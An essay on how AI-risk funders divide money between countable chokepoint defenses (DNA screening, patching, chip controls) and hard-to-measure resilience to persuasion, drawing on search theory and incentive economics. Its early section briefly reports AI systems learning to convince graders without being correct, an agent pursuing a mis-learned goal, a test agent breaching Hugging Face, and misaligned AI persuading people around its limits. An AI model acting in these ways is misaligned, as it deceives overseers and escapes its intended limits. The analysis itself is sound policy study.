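# The streetlight effect in AI risk spending: countable chokepoint defenses and hard-to-measure resilience to persuasion

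## Two kinds of defense and the question of how to divide effort between them

Governments, companies and charities now spend money on protecting society from dangerous artificial intelligence, and much of what they pay for falls into two kinds. Some protections guard a narrow point that an attacker has to pass through, such as the company that makes synthetic DNA to order. Others try to make a whole population harder to deceive, for instance by teaching schoolchildren how to judge what they read. A company's records can show how many DNA orders it has checked, but there is no agreed way to measure how much harder a country has become to fool. Funders may therefore favor DNA screening because its results are easier to count, even if the schools do more good. This is usually called the streetlight effect, which means putting effort where results are easy to see instead of where it would do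 the most good.

### How AI could do harm

The danger can start with a person who uses an AI system as a tool, or with a misaligned system, meaning one that behaves in ways its developers never intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes two ways a system can become misaligned. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human graders that they were right, without making them right more often. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The concern is that a far more capable system could pursue the wrong goal in the same way.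 Experts disagree sharply about this risk. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think such systems will never have the necessary abilities.

Either way, the harm has to reach the world by some route, and one is through computers. An attacker finds a weakness in a program, writes code to exploit it, and uses the access to steal data or shut something down. AI systems are especially good at finding weaknesses and writing code. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish on its own. Five months later, during a test, one of OpenAI's agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026).

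AI could also help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A model can supply instructions and explain why a laboratory procedure failed. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a recent model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. How much this adds to the danger is uncertain, because someone still has to obtain the materials and do the work.

The remaining route is persuasion. An AI system can write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, spread extremist views, or gain a lonely user's trust and then ask for favors. Experiments have shown that conversations with AI can change people's beliefs. A misaligned system could get around its own limits by persuading people to do what it can't do itself.

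### Defenses at a chokepoint

A chokepoint defense is a safeguard at a narrow point that many attacks must pass through. The clearest example is the screening of DNA orders. The genetic code of a virus is often short, and anyone can find many such sequences online. The code of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is about 30,000 letters long. But building a virus from scratch also requires physical DNA, which commercial providers make to order and ship in fragments. Before shipping, a provider can check whether the order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

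The fullest case for guarding this point is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The guide reports a comparison of synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, which found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA, whereas an attacker who cannot get a particular laboratory animal can switch to a pathogen that does not require it. A DNA order also gives some indication of its purpose, unlike an order for pipettes. Only about 200 companies in the world make gene-length DNA, most of them in a handful of countries.

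The ranking comes from Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), whose guide, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, presents the strategy of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that runs its own DNA security program. They acknowledge that a chokepoint can widen. Scientists can now assemble genomes from fragments much shorter than a gene, so checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. The team says it would give lower priority to measures it has long championed if the technology made them less useful.

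On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a new policy on screening synthetic DNA orders, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes in detail (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that also works on biological threats). When the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who buys synthetic DNA with federal life-science money must use suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more letters. The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories and companies, which limits its coverage, meaning the share of the relevant activity that a chokepoint defense reaches.

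A flaw in widely used software is also a chokepoint, because a fix, called a patch, blocks every attacker who relies on that flaw once users install it. In November 2026 a serious flaw came to light in Java, a programming language used at about 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Oracle, the company behind Java, released a critical patch and urged its customers to install it, as TechSpot reported in *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks, airlines* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an effort with about 50 partners that used AI to find flaws in critical software so quickly that verifying, disclosing and patching them became the bottleneck. The number of flaws found therefore does not show how many have been fixed.

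Chips are a third chokepoint, because training and running the most capable models takes large numbers of specialized processors that very few companies can manufacture. A government can require the seller to apply for a license before exporting them, as the United States began to do in 2022 for sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities by contributors from 13 countries, says that the points where customers get access to hardware and cloud computing are good places to see who is using computing power, and for what. It also warns that determined adversaries can get around most monitoring of AI. An order for chips reveals less about possible harm than an order for DNA, which may contain a piece of the smallpox genome, because processors look the same whoever orders them.

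### Resilience to persuasion

Persuasion has no chokepoint equivalent to the DNA supplier. A manipulative message can arrive through a chatbot, a phone call or a video shared by a friend. No one could write a list of dangerous sentences to screen for, since the same words may be honest advice from one speaker and manipulation from another. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness, from rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument. They add that researchers disagree about the boundary between the two, and that rules strict enough to limit manipulation would probably also interfere with useful teaching and emotional support.

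So much of the defense has to rest with the people whom manipulation targets. Resilience to persuasion, which some writers call collective epistemic resilience, is a society's capacity to resist, notice, correct and recover from manipulation while still accepting good evidence and argument. The last condition matters because a population that believed nothing would be very hard to manipulate but would also ignore a true flood warning.

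Two days before an election, a forged recording might appear in which an official seems to announce that polling stations have moved. Media literacy, the skill of judging where a message comes from and whether to believe it, would lead some listeners to check the recording before passing it on, but they would need an election office they trust to check with. Others would already have believed the recording and would need a correction before they set out for the wrong building. These defenses depend on one another, because a fast correction from an office that nobody trusts will not get many people to the right place.

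A single field can have both chokepoint and diffuse defenses. Biology, for example, also has diffuse defenses such as contact tracing, vaccine stockpiles and cleaner indoor air. Persuasion has some partial chokepoints. A company can filter what its own chatbot writes, or put a hidden mark in the videos its model generates. These safeguards are limited because some capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and a user who runs one privately can remove the safeguards.

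Many people in the field use the word "resilience" much more broadly than this report does. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues use it for a society's ability to resist any shock or harm from AI or keep working through it, and then to recover and adapt. They list DNA screening and finding and patching software weaknesses as resilience measures, in the same table as media literacy and the correction of fakes. The Singapore Consensus likewise puts preparation for biological and cyber threats under "societal resilience", next to AI literacy and the ability of institutions to recover from disruption. Funders also use the word broadly. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba names the first four areas of the OpenAI Foundation's resilience program as bio-resilience, cyber-resilience, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience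 with Rosalind Biodefense* announces a program that gives vetted biodefense developers access to a specialized model.

The broad usage is fine, but someone who adds up spending on "resilience" could be counting mostly biosecurity and cyberdefense, and would then conclude that society's defenses against manipulation are well funded. Below, "resilience" has only the narrow sense of a society's diffuse capacity to cope with persuasion.

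### Outputs, outcomes and indicators

Suppose a city puts more police officers on patrol. The patrols are an output, meaning what a program does or delivers. The outcome is the change in harm or risk that the program causes, in this case the burglaries and assaults that the extra patrols prevented. Nobody can observe a prevented burglary, so the city relies on an indicator, an observable stand-in for safety such as the number of arrests. This indicator is unreliable because arrests may rise when police catch a larger share of burglars, when there are more burglars to catch, or when officers under pressure to show results arrest people for minor offenses. Arrests may also fall while the city gets safer, if the patrols deter burglars.

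Orders screened, flaws patched and licenses reviewed are outputs, like the patrols. The outcome would be attacks averted, which is not much easier to measure for chokepoint defenses than for other defenses. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so there is no decline in attacks to credit to screening. But screening does have a good test halfway between output and outcome. An investigator can order a worrying sequence and see whether it arrives. The guide describes its own test, in which a short fragment of the Ebola genome was shipped to a shared office and nobody asked the buyers any questions. According to NTI, the federal standards agency NIST will run tests of this sort on suppliers and screening software under the new American policy. A security team can similarly test a patched program by trying the old attack again.

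Media literacy programs also have outputs that are easy to count, such as lessons taught and teachers trained, but their effect on a whole population is hard to measure. Researchers can test small pieces. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite in the safety report, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7 to 21.6 percent. That result concerns those viewers and those videos, and there is no agreed method for judging from such results whether a country of fifty million people would resist a long campaign of manipulation. The measurement gap is this difference in how well anyone can measure the results of the two kinds of work.

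Does the gap in measurability bias how funders and governments divide their effort, and what could close it? Spending totals alone don't settle the first question. In September 2026 OpenAI committed US$1 billion to cyberdefense, in a package of AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits Times. A fund that OpenAI and Microsoft set up for societal resilience, which supports such things as watermarking and public education about AI risks, has $2 million, according to the safety report. But a funder who feared power cuts and pandemics more than propaganda would spend in much the same way even with perfect measures of everything. Countable defenses can also be short of staff. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA screening.

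A bad measure of resilience to persuasion could be worse than no measure. Suppose a ministry pays schools according to how many false stories their pupils reject. If the test includes only false stories, a school could earn the full payment by teaching pupils to disbelieve everything.

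## What the streetlight effect is, and when favoring the measurable is reasonable

The streetlight effect takes its name from an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk man crawling under a streetlight, looking for his keys. The man says he dropped them in the park but is searching here because the light is better.

### From Nasreddin to Abraham Kaplan

A similar story features Nasreddin Hodja, a wise fool whose adventures people tell across the Muslim world. O'Toole's *Joke* (2013), a post to a mailing list on the history of American English, quotes a version from a 1989 collection. Nasreddin loses a ring in his living room and looks for it in the yard, and when his wife asks why, he answers that the room is too dark. In Idries Shah's telling, reproduced in Goodreads' *The Exploits and Subtleties of Mulla Nasrudin Quotes*, he has lost a key. Stories about Juha, his Arab counterpart, go back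 to the 9th century, according to the Library of Congress (2018), but this one may be newer, since storytellers kept adding new ones.

The earliest city version O'Toole had found appeared in the Boston Herald in May 1924. In it, a man is on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight, hunting for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. An earlier post, also titled *Joke*, quotes a 1932 version from a Boy Scout magazine, still with no drunk, and one from a 1945 joke dictionary that includes the drunk, the policeman and the lamppost.

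The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into social science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964). He called the behavior it describes "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled much of the work in the behavioral sciences. He also complained that his fellow philosophers of science had spent years on tidy sentences such as "all crows are black", because their logical tools suited such sentences, and had paid little attention to how scientists actually reasoned. The linguist Noam Chomsky later used the same joke to make the opposite point, that science looks where the light is because it has no other choice.

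Kaplan and Chomsky can both be right, because looking in the light is only sometimes a mistake. The joke applies to a funder only if the money is in the wrong place and ease of measurement is the reason it is there.

### Related ideas

Writers often mention the streetlight effect together with several other ideas about measurement, including Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, who was advising the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. When British governments set targets for the money supply to hold down inflation, the link between the money supply and spending became much less reliable. Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure after someone starts using it to guide decisions, so a funder can run into it even after choosing the right program.

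The psychologist Donald Campbell made the related argument that the more an official number is used in decisions, the more the people it affects will corrupt it and distort the work it is meant to measure. In 2011, state investigators found that Atlanta teachers had changed pupils' answers on the tests officials used to judge their schools. The drunk in the joke, by contrast, isn't cheating anyone and sincerely wants to find his keys.

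The McNamara fallacy starts with measuring whatever is easy to measure and ends with concluding that the rest does not exist. That makes it an error of belief, unlike the streetlight effect, in which the drunk searches under the light but still knows that what he lost is in the park. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich named the fallacy in 1971 after Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War. As the story goes, Brigadier General Edward Lansdale told McNamara in 1962 that his list of measures for the war lacked the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara penciled the item in, then erased it because Lansdale could not say how to measure it.

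Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. They will see the result equally well either way, so visibility doesn't explain the preference. *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends this kind of caution. It objects to treating two equal probabilities alike when the reasoning behind one is much shakier. On this view, someone less sure of the reasoning should be more hesitant to act on it.

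### When to start in the light

Whether to begin under the streetlight depends on how likely the keys are to be there, how likely the searcher is to notice them if they are, and how long each look takes. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a searcher looking for an object hidden in one of several boxes. For each box, p is the chance that the object is inside, q is the chance that a single look will find it if it is, and c is the time a look takes, which Lidbetter treats as its cost. To find the object in the least time on average, the searcher should always look next where p × q / c is largest, and should revise p after every look that fails. David Blackwell solved the problem first, and Black published an independent solution in 1965.

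Comparing two looks, A and B, in different boxes shows why. Doing A first saves the cost of B whenever A succeeds, so on average it saves A's chance of success times B's cost. Doing B first saves, on average, B's chance of success times A's cost. A should therefore go first if it has the higher chance of success per unit of cost, where a look's chance of success is p × q.

Suppose the keys have a 20 percent chance of being in the lit area, where a look would find them nine times out of ten if they are there, and an 80 percent chance of being in the dark, where a look would find them one time in ten. A look takes the same effort in both places.

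| | Lit area | Dark area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the keys are there (p) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance of seeing them if they are (q) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Value of the first look (p × q) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Chance the keys are there after one failed look in the light | about 0.02 | about 0.98 |
| Value of the next look | about 0.02 | about 0.10 |

So the searcher should look under the lamp first, even though the keys are probably somewhere else. If he doesn't find them, he should leave at once, because a look there would nearly always find the keys if they were there. He should then look fifteen times in the dark before looking under the lamp again. By then he has about an 82 percent chance of having found his keys, compared with at most 20 percent if he had stayed under the lamp.

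Differences in effort can reverse the order. If a look in the light took three times as much effort as one in the dark, its value would fall to 0.06 and the searcher should begin in the dark. In the joke, the man knows he dropped his keys elsewhere, so p is zero under the streetlight and better light would not help him find them.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimates used in it. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of search, distinguishes the true chance of finding a target from the chance the searcher thinks he has. An optimal plan maximizes the chance he thinks he has. Someone who spends every night under the lamp may come to think that most lost keys turn up there, and put p at 0.6 instead of 0.2. In this example the mistake does little harm because he can tell when he hasn't found his keys, so he moves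 to the dark after two looks in the light instead of one.

Unlike lost keys, attackers can choose where to be. Lidbetter also considers a hider who wants the search to take as long as possible. One natural strategy is to favor places where looking is slow or unreliable, in such proportions that the searcher has no reason to start in one place over another. With the detection chances above, such a hider would choose the dark nine times out of ten. This isn't always the hider's best strategy, but the best one always gives every place some chance of being chosen. If the hider never used the lit area, the searcher would stop looking there, and it would become the safest place to hide. Similarly, few attacks may come through a chokepoint because it is guarded, so their low number is a poor reason to remove the guard.

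### When many people search at once

The search rule assumes a single searcher. When several people can learn from each other's results, the group can search too little even if each person acts sensibly. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) model this in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*. In their model, everyone knows the odds and chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, regardless of risk.

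In a simple example that fits their model, there are five projects, each with a 70 percent chance of being worth nothing, a 20 percent chance of being worth 30 and a 10 percent chance of being worth 100. Five researchers choose projects in two rounds, and after the first round everybody learns what the chosen projects were worth. Any number of researchers can share a project without reducing its value. With no information at the start, the researchers spread out over all five projects. They have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one worth 100, and each can expect a total of about 70 over the two rounds.

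Now suppose everyone learns beforehand that one particular project is worth 30. A researcher who takes it twice gets 60 for certain, while one who tries an unknown project first can expect only 53. All five therefore take the known project. Each gets 60 instead of 70, and nobody finds a project worth 100. Trying an unknown project would have helped the other four, but a researcher who considers only their own payoff has no reason to count that benefit.

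Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment with five unknown options. When they revealed a middling option in advance, groups earned 5 percent less and were 56 percent less likely to find the best one. Revealing a poor option made no significant difference, and revealing an excellent one helped. They then looked at research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. When early work had found a moderately promising gene, scientists were 16 percentage points less likely to go on to report a major breakthrough than when it had found only poor candidates, and the breakthrough came 2.8 years later on average. To check that the early findings caused the delay, they used the fact that a human gene is cheaper to study when mice share it. Scientists tend to study such genes first for that reason alone, so for some diseases the early data were promising more or less by luck, and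 the result was still there when the researchers used this variation.

Funders of AI defenses may be in a similar position. A foundation that pays for the first careful trial of a national media literacy program bears the whole cost, and every other foundation can read the results for free. But the model fits these funders only loosely, because it assumes that early data accurately show what a project is worth, and a count of screened DNA orders does not show what screening is worth. Hoelzemann and colleagues suspect that imprecise or biased data would make the streetlight effect stronger. They also found that the effect weakens when latecomers earn less than pioneers, so a foundation that badly wants credit for a discovery may be less prone to it.

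### Where the comparison with lost keys fails

A streetlight makes a search more likely to succeed, but being easy to count doesn't make a defense more effective. The value of a defense per dollar depends on how likely an attack is to come by the route it guards, how much harm the attack would do, what share of such attacks the defense would stop, and what the defense costs. Screening software blocks the same orders whether or not the supplier publishes how many it blocked. If a teacher gets her pupils into the habit of checking a recording before they share it, the habit protects them even if nobody tests them on it.

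The need to look where the light is doesn't justify spending on countable defenses. In the search rule, q is the chance that looking works. For a defense, the matching quantity is the chance that it stops the attack. A funder who uses ease of measurement instead could favor a useless program over an excellent one, because the useless one may be easier to measure.

Counting does help indirectly. It lets people learn, as IFP did when its Ebola order went through and exposed a gap that suppliers can close. It lets funders hold contractors to account for checks they never did, and it lets a security team find and repair a patch that doesn't hold. A defense that people keep correcting may well end up better than one that started equally good but never got feedback. This is a good reason to prefer measurable work, as long as somebody uses the measurements.

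Whether it is reasonable to favor the measurable depends largely on whether the measure can reveal failure. The IFP buyers found out whether they had succeeded. A funder can't learn this from a yearly total of screened orders, which will be large whether or not the risk has fallen, so a funder who watches only that total will never have a reason to look elsewhere.

### Discounting weak estimates

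A stronger argument for measurable programs starts from the fact that some estimates deserve more trust than others. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky made it in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was responding to people who rank charities by multiplying rough guesses together and then give to the one that ranks highest. His simplest example compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more, and he thinks they are right.

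A beer-rating site that Karnofsky cites builds this caution into its rankings. It treats every beer as if it started with ten reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.88. The three reviews may well be accurate, but they could also come from the brewer's friends.

Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky needed a more general formula. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. It starts with a prior, meaning what one would expect of a program before seeing any evidence about it in particular. The prior has a mean and a variance, a measure of how widely such programs differ. An estimate of the program's effect has a variance too, which reflects how large its error is likely to be. If both follow the familiar bell curve,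 the best combined judgment is an average of the two in which each counts in proportion to one divided by its variance:

Adjusted estimate = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

Suppose that programs of a certain kind do 2 units of good on average, with a variance of 4, and that analysts estimate two new ones at 10 each. A large trial supports the first estimate, which has an error variance of 1. The fraction in brackets is then 4/5, and the adjusted estimate is 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 8.4. The second estimate is mostly guesswork, with an error variance of 16, so the fraction falls to 1/5 and the adjusted estimate to 3.6. The second program would need a raw estimate of 34 to match the first program's adjusted estimate. On this evidence the first program is likely to do more good, so a funder can prefer it without being timid.

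A funder picking from a long list has another reason for caution. As *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* discusses, the option with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate happens to be too high. If twenty programs all do 2 units of good and the error variance is 16, the best-looking one will appear to do about 9.5 on average. With an error variance of 1, it would appear to do about 3.9. A funder who took estimates at face value would therefore keep choosing the programs that people knew least about.

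Karnofsky adds that if donors ignored the quality of evidence, charities would do best to claim that they work on the most valuable problems and keep quiet about details that might show otherwise. *error adjusted expected value* (2011), a sympathetic blog post on the essay, applies its argument to disasters, saying that a well-established chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth should carry more weight than a similar number that someone made up about a frightening future technology.

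The choice of prior matters a great deal, and Karnofsky admits that he can't say exactly what it should be for charities. In the comments, David Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved for one kind of health charity and assumed that it came from the top 5 percent. He calculated that the typical charity of that kind saves a life for about $4,500 if they differ enormously in how cost-effective they are, and for about $260 if they differ much less. Toby Ord, a philosopher, agreed in another comment that one should adjust rough estimates, but disputed the shape of the prior. A bell curve gives almost no chance to extreme values, so an extreme claim with weak support counts for almost nothing. That suits ordinary health programs fairly well, but it may be a serious mistake with catastrophes, where most of the expected harm can come from rare, enormous events. These might include an engineered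 pandemic or a campaign of manipulation that left a country unable to hold a credible election.

### When missing evidence becomes evidence of no effect

People can misuse the discount even when they have the right prior. The discount pulls a weak estimate toward the prior, which is seldom zero. In the example above, a program with no evidence has an expected effect of 2, so a funder who enters zero because nobody has measured it discounts it far more than the formula justifies. As Ord points out, the adjustment can also raise an estimate. If a poor study put a program's effect at 0, the adjusted estimate would be 1.6, compared with 0.4 if a precise study had found the same result.

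Failing to find an effect is evidence against it only if the search could have found one. Suppose a funder thinks a media literacy course has a 50 percent chance of working, and a trial then finds no effect. If the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a working course and a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting success for a useless one, the chance that the course works drops to about 17 percent. If the trial was so small that it had only a 10 percent chance of detecting a working course, the chance drops to about 49 percent. Without any trial, it stays at 50 percent. People who say there is "no evidence" for a program often don't say whether a large trial found no effect, a small trial found no effect, or nobody ran a trial.

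Funders can also easily attach the small error to the wrong quantity. A DNA supplier may know exactly how many orders it screened last year, but the number of attacks this prevented is highly uncertain. If a funder estimates the benefits of screening and of school lessons at 10 units each, and both estimates have an error variance of 16, it should lower both to 3.6. Giving screening 8.4 because its records are exact would confuse an output (orders screened) with an outcome (attacks prevented). Tests with undercover orders make the estimate for screening somewhat more certain, so they, rather than the records, may justify a smaller discount.

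### A test for bias

A funder's division of money between two defenses is biased if the funder would move money from one to the other once the two became equally easy to measure, with no change in the effects that the evidence supports expecting from each. The size of the bias is the amount the funder would move.

A foundation might give most of its money to DNA screening because, after a proper discount, it expects 8.4 units of good from screening and 3.6 from school lessons. Better measurement that left those figures unchanged would give it no reason to move its money, so it passes the test. Another foundation might believe that its next million dollars would do more good in schools, but spend the money on screening because its board wants a figure for the annual report. This foundation fails the test because it would give the million to schools if lessons came with equally good figures.

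The expected effects must include the gains from learning and correction over time, because these are a legitimate advantage of measurable work and a funder should not fail the test for counting them. They must also be the effects the evidence supports, even if the funder's own estimates differ. Otherwise a foundation could pass by entering zero for every unmeasured program and following its own spreadsheet.

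A funder who dislikes uncertain odds simply because they are uncertain, like the people who avoid Ellsberg's second urn, would fail this test. Defenders of such caution may think the test too strict, but the funder is giving up expected protection to feel surer about it. The bias can also favor what is hard to measure. A foundation might prefer school lessons to DNA screening because nobody could ever show that the lessons failed.

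## How uneven measurement can shift effort, and evidence from other fields

Economists and political scientists have studied how people in many other fields divide their effort between work that shows up in figures and work that doesn't. This evidence is useful because nobody can make school lessons as easy to measure as DNA screening and then watch whether funders move their money.

### One worker, two tasks

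The best-known explanation of how a measure can shift effort comes from economic theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher. Standardized tests measure her pupils' basic skills but not their curiosity or independent thinking. If the school pays her a bonus for test scores, she has a reason to work harder, but also a reason to replace class debates with test preparation.

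The model assumes that the worker decides how much effort to give each task. The employer sees only signals of this effort, such as test scores, which contain random error. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to the signals, and the worker dislikes risk. In the simplest version, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like working up to a point. A teacher on a fixed salary therefore still does some work, and since she gains nothing by favoring either task, she is willing to divide her time as the school asks. This assumption is important because a fixed salary would get no work from someone who worked only for a bonus.

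A simplified case shows how much the bonus can reduce the value of the teacher's work. Suppose she divides ten units of effort between the measured task (e1) and the unmeasured one (e2), and the value of her work is √e1 + √e2. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a task adds less value than the one before.

| Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task | Value | Loss compared with an even split |
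|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | none |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 | 2% |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 11% |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 29% |

A moderate tilt toward the measured task does little damage. Most of the loss comes from moving the last unit of effort out of the unmeasured task. The bonus might also make the teacher work more in total, but if she put all her effort into the tests, she would need twenty units, twice as many as before, to get back to 4.47.

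The loss is greater when one task is worthless without the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a home remodeling job in which the owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. They assume the job has no value without any attention to detail. In their model, even a small bonus for punctuality makes the builder stop paying attention to detail, because only punctuality earns extra money. The best contract is then a flat fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They think this explains why home remodeling contracts seldom reward punctuality, while contracts for commercial buildings, whose quality is easier to specify and check, often do.

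When the tasks compete less fiercely and the worker keeps doing some of each, a weak bonus may be better than none. With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best bonus per unit of measured work is:

Best bonus = (B1 − k × B2) / (1 + r × σ² × s)

B1 and B2 are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and k is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. In the denominator, which accounts for risk, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the error in the measure, and s is how far the bonus must rise to get one more unit of measured work.

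Suppose the measure is perfect, so σ² is zero, and one more unit is worth 10 on the measured task and 8 on the unmeasured one. If each measured unit displaces half an unmeasured one, the best bonus is 10 − 4, or 6. If an unmeasured unit were worth 24 instead, the best bonus would be −2, and the school would do better to discourage test preparation than to reward it. A more accurate test wouldn't change this, because it would still leave out the other task. But k can also be negative, as when drilling pupils in reading makes it easier to teach them everything else. If each measured unit adds a quarter of an unmeasured one, again worth 8, the best bonus is 10 + 2, or 12.

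Experiments with teachers have found both patterns. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman randomly chose schools in which teachers could earn bonuses for better results in math and language. After two years, their pupils scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than others in math and 0.17 higher in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which there was no bonus. But in a similar experiment in Kenya, teachers mainly held more exam preparation sessions, and the gains did not last once the bonuses ended.

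Businesses also provide some evidence. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a fast-food franchise owner usually keeps at least 90 percent of sales revenue, whereas the manager of an identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no bonus. The franchise owner loses money if the restaurant gets a bad reputation, so a strong incentive to sell does not lead to neglect. A manager with the same incentive would not bear that loss and might let the restaurant deteriorate to raise this month's sales. The pattern fits the model, though it could have other causes.

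For AI defenses, the worker might be a program officer at a foundation and the employer its board. If the board praises her for the number of DNA orders screened and has no figure for the effect of school lessons, she has the same reason as the teacher to neglect the lessons. Her tasks also compete more directly than the teacher's, since any dollar she spends on screening can't go to schools. However, donors may increase the whole budget if they see good figures, just as a teacher may work longer for a bonus. The model applies only if somebody rewards the countable work. A philanthropist who spends her own money and reports to no one may still be biased toward that work, but the bias would need another cause.

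One remedy is to split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks, with no bonus, even if the two are equally good at everything.

### What managers can see

The teacher's employer can at least measure one of her tasks well, but many public agencies can't do even that. In his book *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe their outputs and whether they can observe their outcomes. The examples below come from *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) by Andrew Natsios, a student of Wilson's who later ran USAID, the American foreign aid agency.

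| | Outcome easy to observe | Outcome hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Output easy to observe** | Production agency, such as the Social Security Administration | Procedural agency, such as the workplace safety regulator |
| **Output hard to observe** | Craft agency, such as the Army Corps of Engineers | Coping agency, such as a police department or a school system |

A manager in a pension office can watch a clerk handle a claim and check that the right payment went out. A manager of safety inspectors can count their visits but not the accidents they prevented. Army engineers may work far from headquarters, but anyone can see whether their bridge stands. A police chief can't follow every officer around or tell how much crime the patrols deter.

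Wilson warned that managers of production agencies may focus mostly on the results that are easiest to count and neglect the rest. The risk is greater if a manager mistakes another kind of agency for a production agency. DNA screening belongs in the procedural group, with safety inspectors, because nobody can count the attacks it prevents. It can look like production work because every order leaves a record. Media literacy lessons belong in the coping group, with the schools that give them.

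A program can leave the coping group when someone finds a way to observe its outcome. In the 1970s, some American prisons began bringing in teenagers for inmates to frighten away from crime. A documentary about one of these programs, *Scared Straight!*, won an Academy Award, and many people who ran or watched the visits were sure that they worked. Randomized trials, taken together, found that teenagers who went on the visits were more likely to commit crimes afterward than similar teenagers who did not go. Without those trials, a funder who trusted the people closest to the work would have kept paying for a harmful program.

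### Measurement in foreign aid

Natsios thinks the American government made the mistake Wilson described when it reformed USAID. He says that from the 1990s on, reformers tried to run it as a production agency, although much of its work was of the coping kind. He divides USAID's work into three kinds: delivering goods and services, such as vaccines and food; building institutions, such as a health ministry that can run its own vaccinations; and persuading governments to change their policies. He argues that the programs "most precisely and easily measured are the least transformational." Vaccinations are easy to count, but he believes that building institutions and changing policies matter most in the long run, and both take years and depend on the cooperation of local politicians.

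He also describes how measurement takes time. At the end of the 1980s, a USAID officer, Nena Vreeland, asked colleagues just back from postings abroad how they had spent their weeks. They said routine requirements, such as preparing for audits and tracking money, had taken almost all of their time.

The budget moved as Natsios's argument would predict. Health programs rose from about 6 percent of American foreign aid in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2008, while programs for democracy and the rule of law received 8 percent in 2009, or 4 percent without Iraq and Afghanistan. But Natsios also gives other reasons for the shift. He says health programs have no organized opponents, whereas honest courts threaten powerful people in recipient countries, and farming programs annoy both environmental groups and American farmers. His figures cannot separate these causes from ease of measurement. He also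 has no measure of how transformational a program is, so his claim about which programs are transformational rests on his experience and that of his colleagues. Even a funder who accepted his argument could still choose vaccines if they cared most about saving children's lives.

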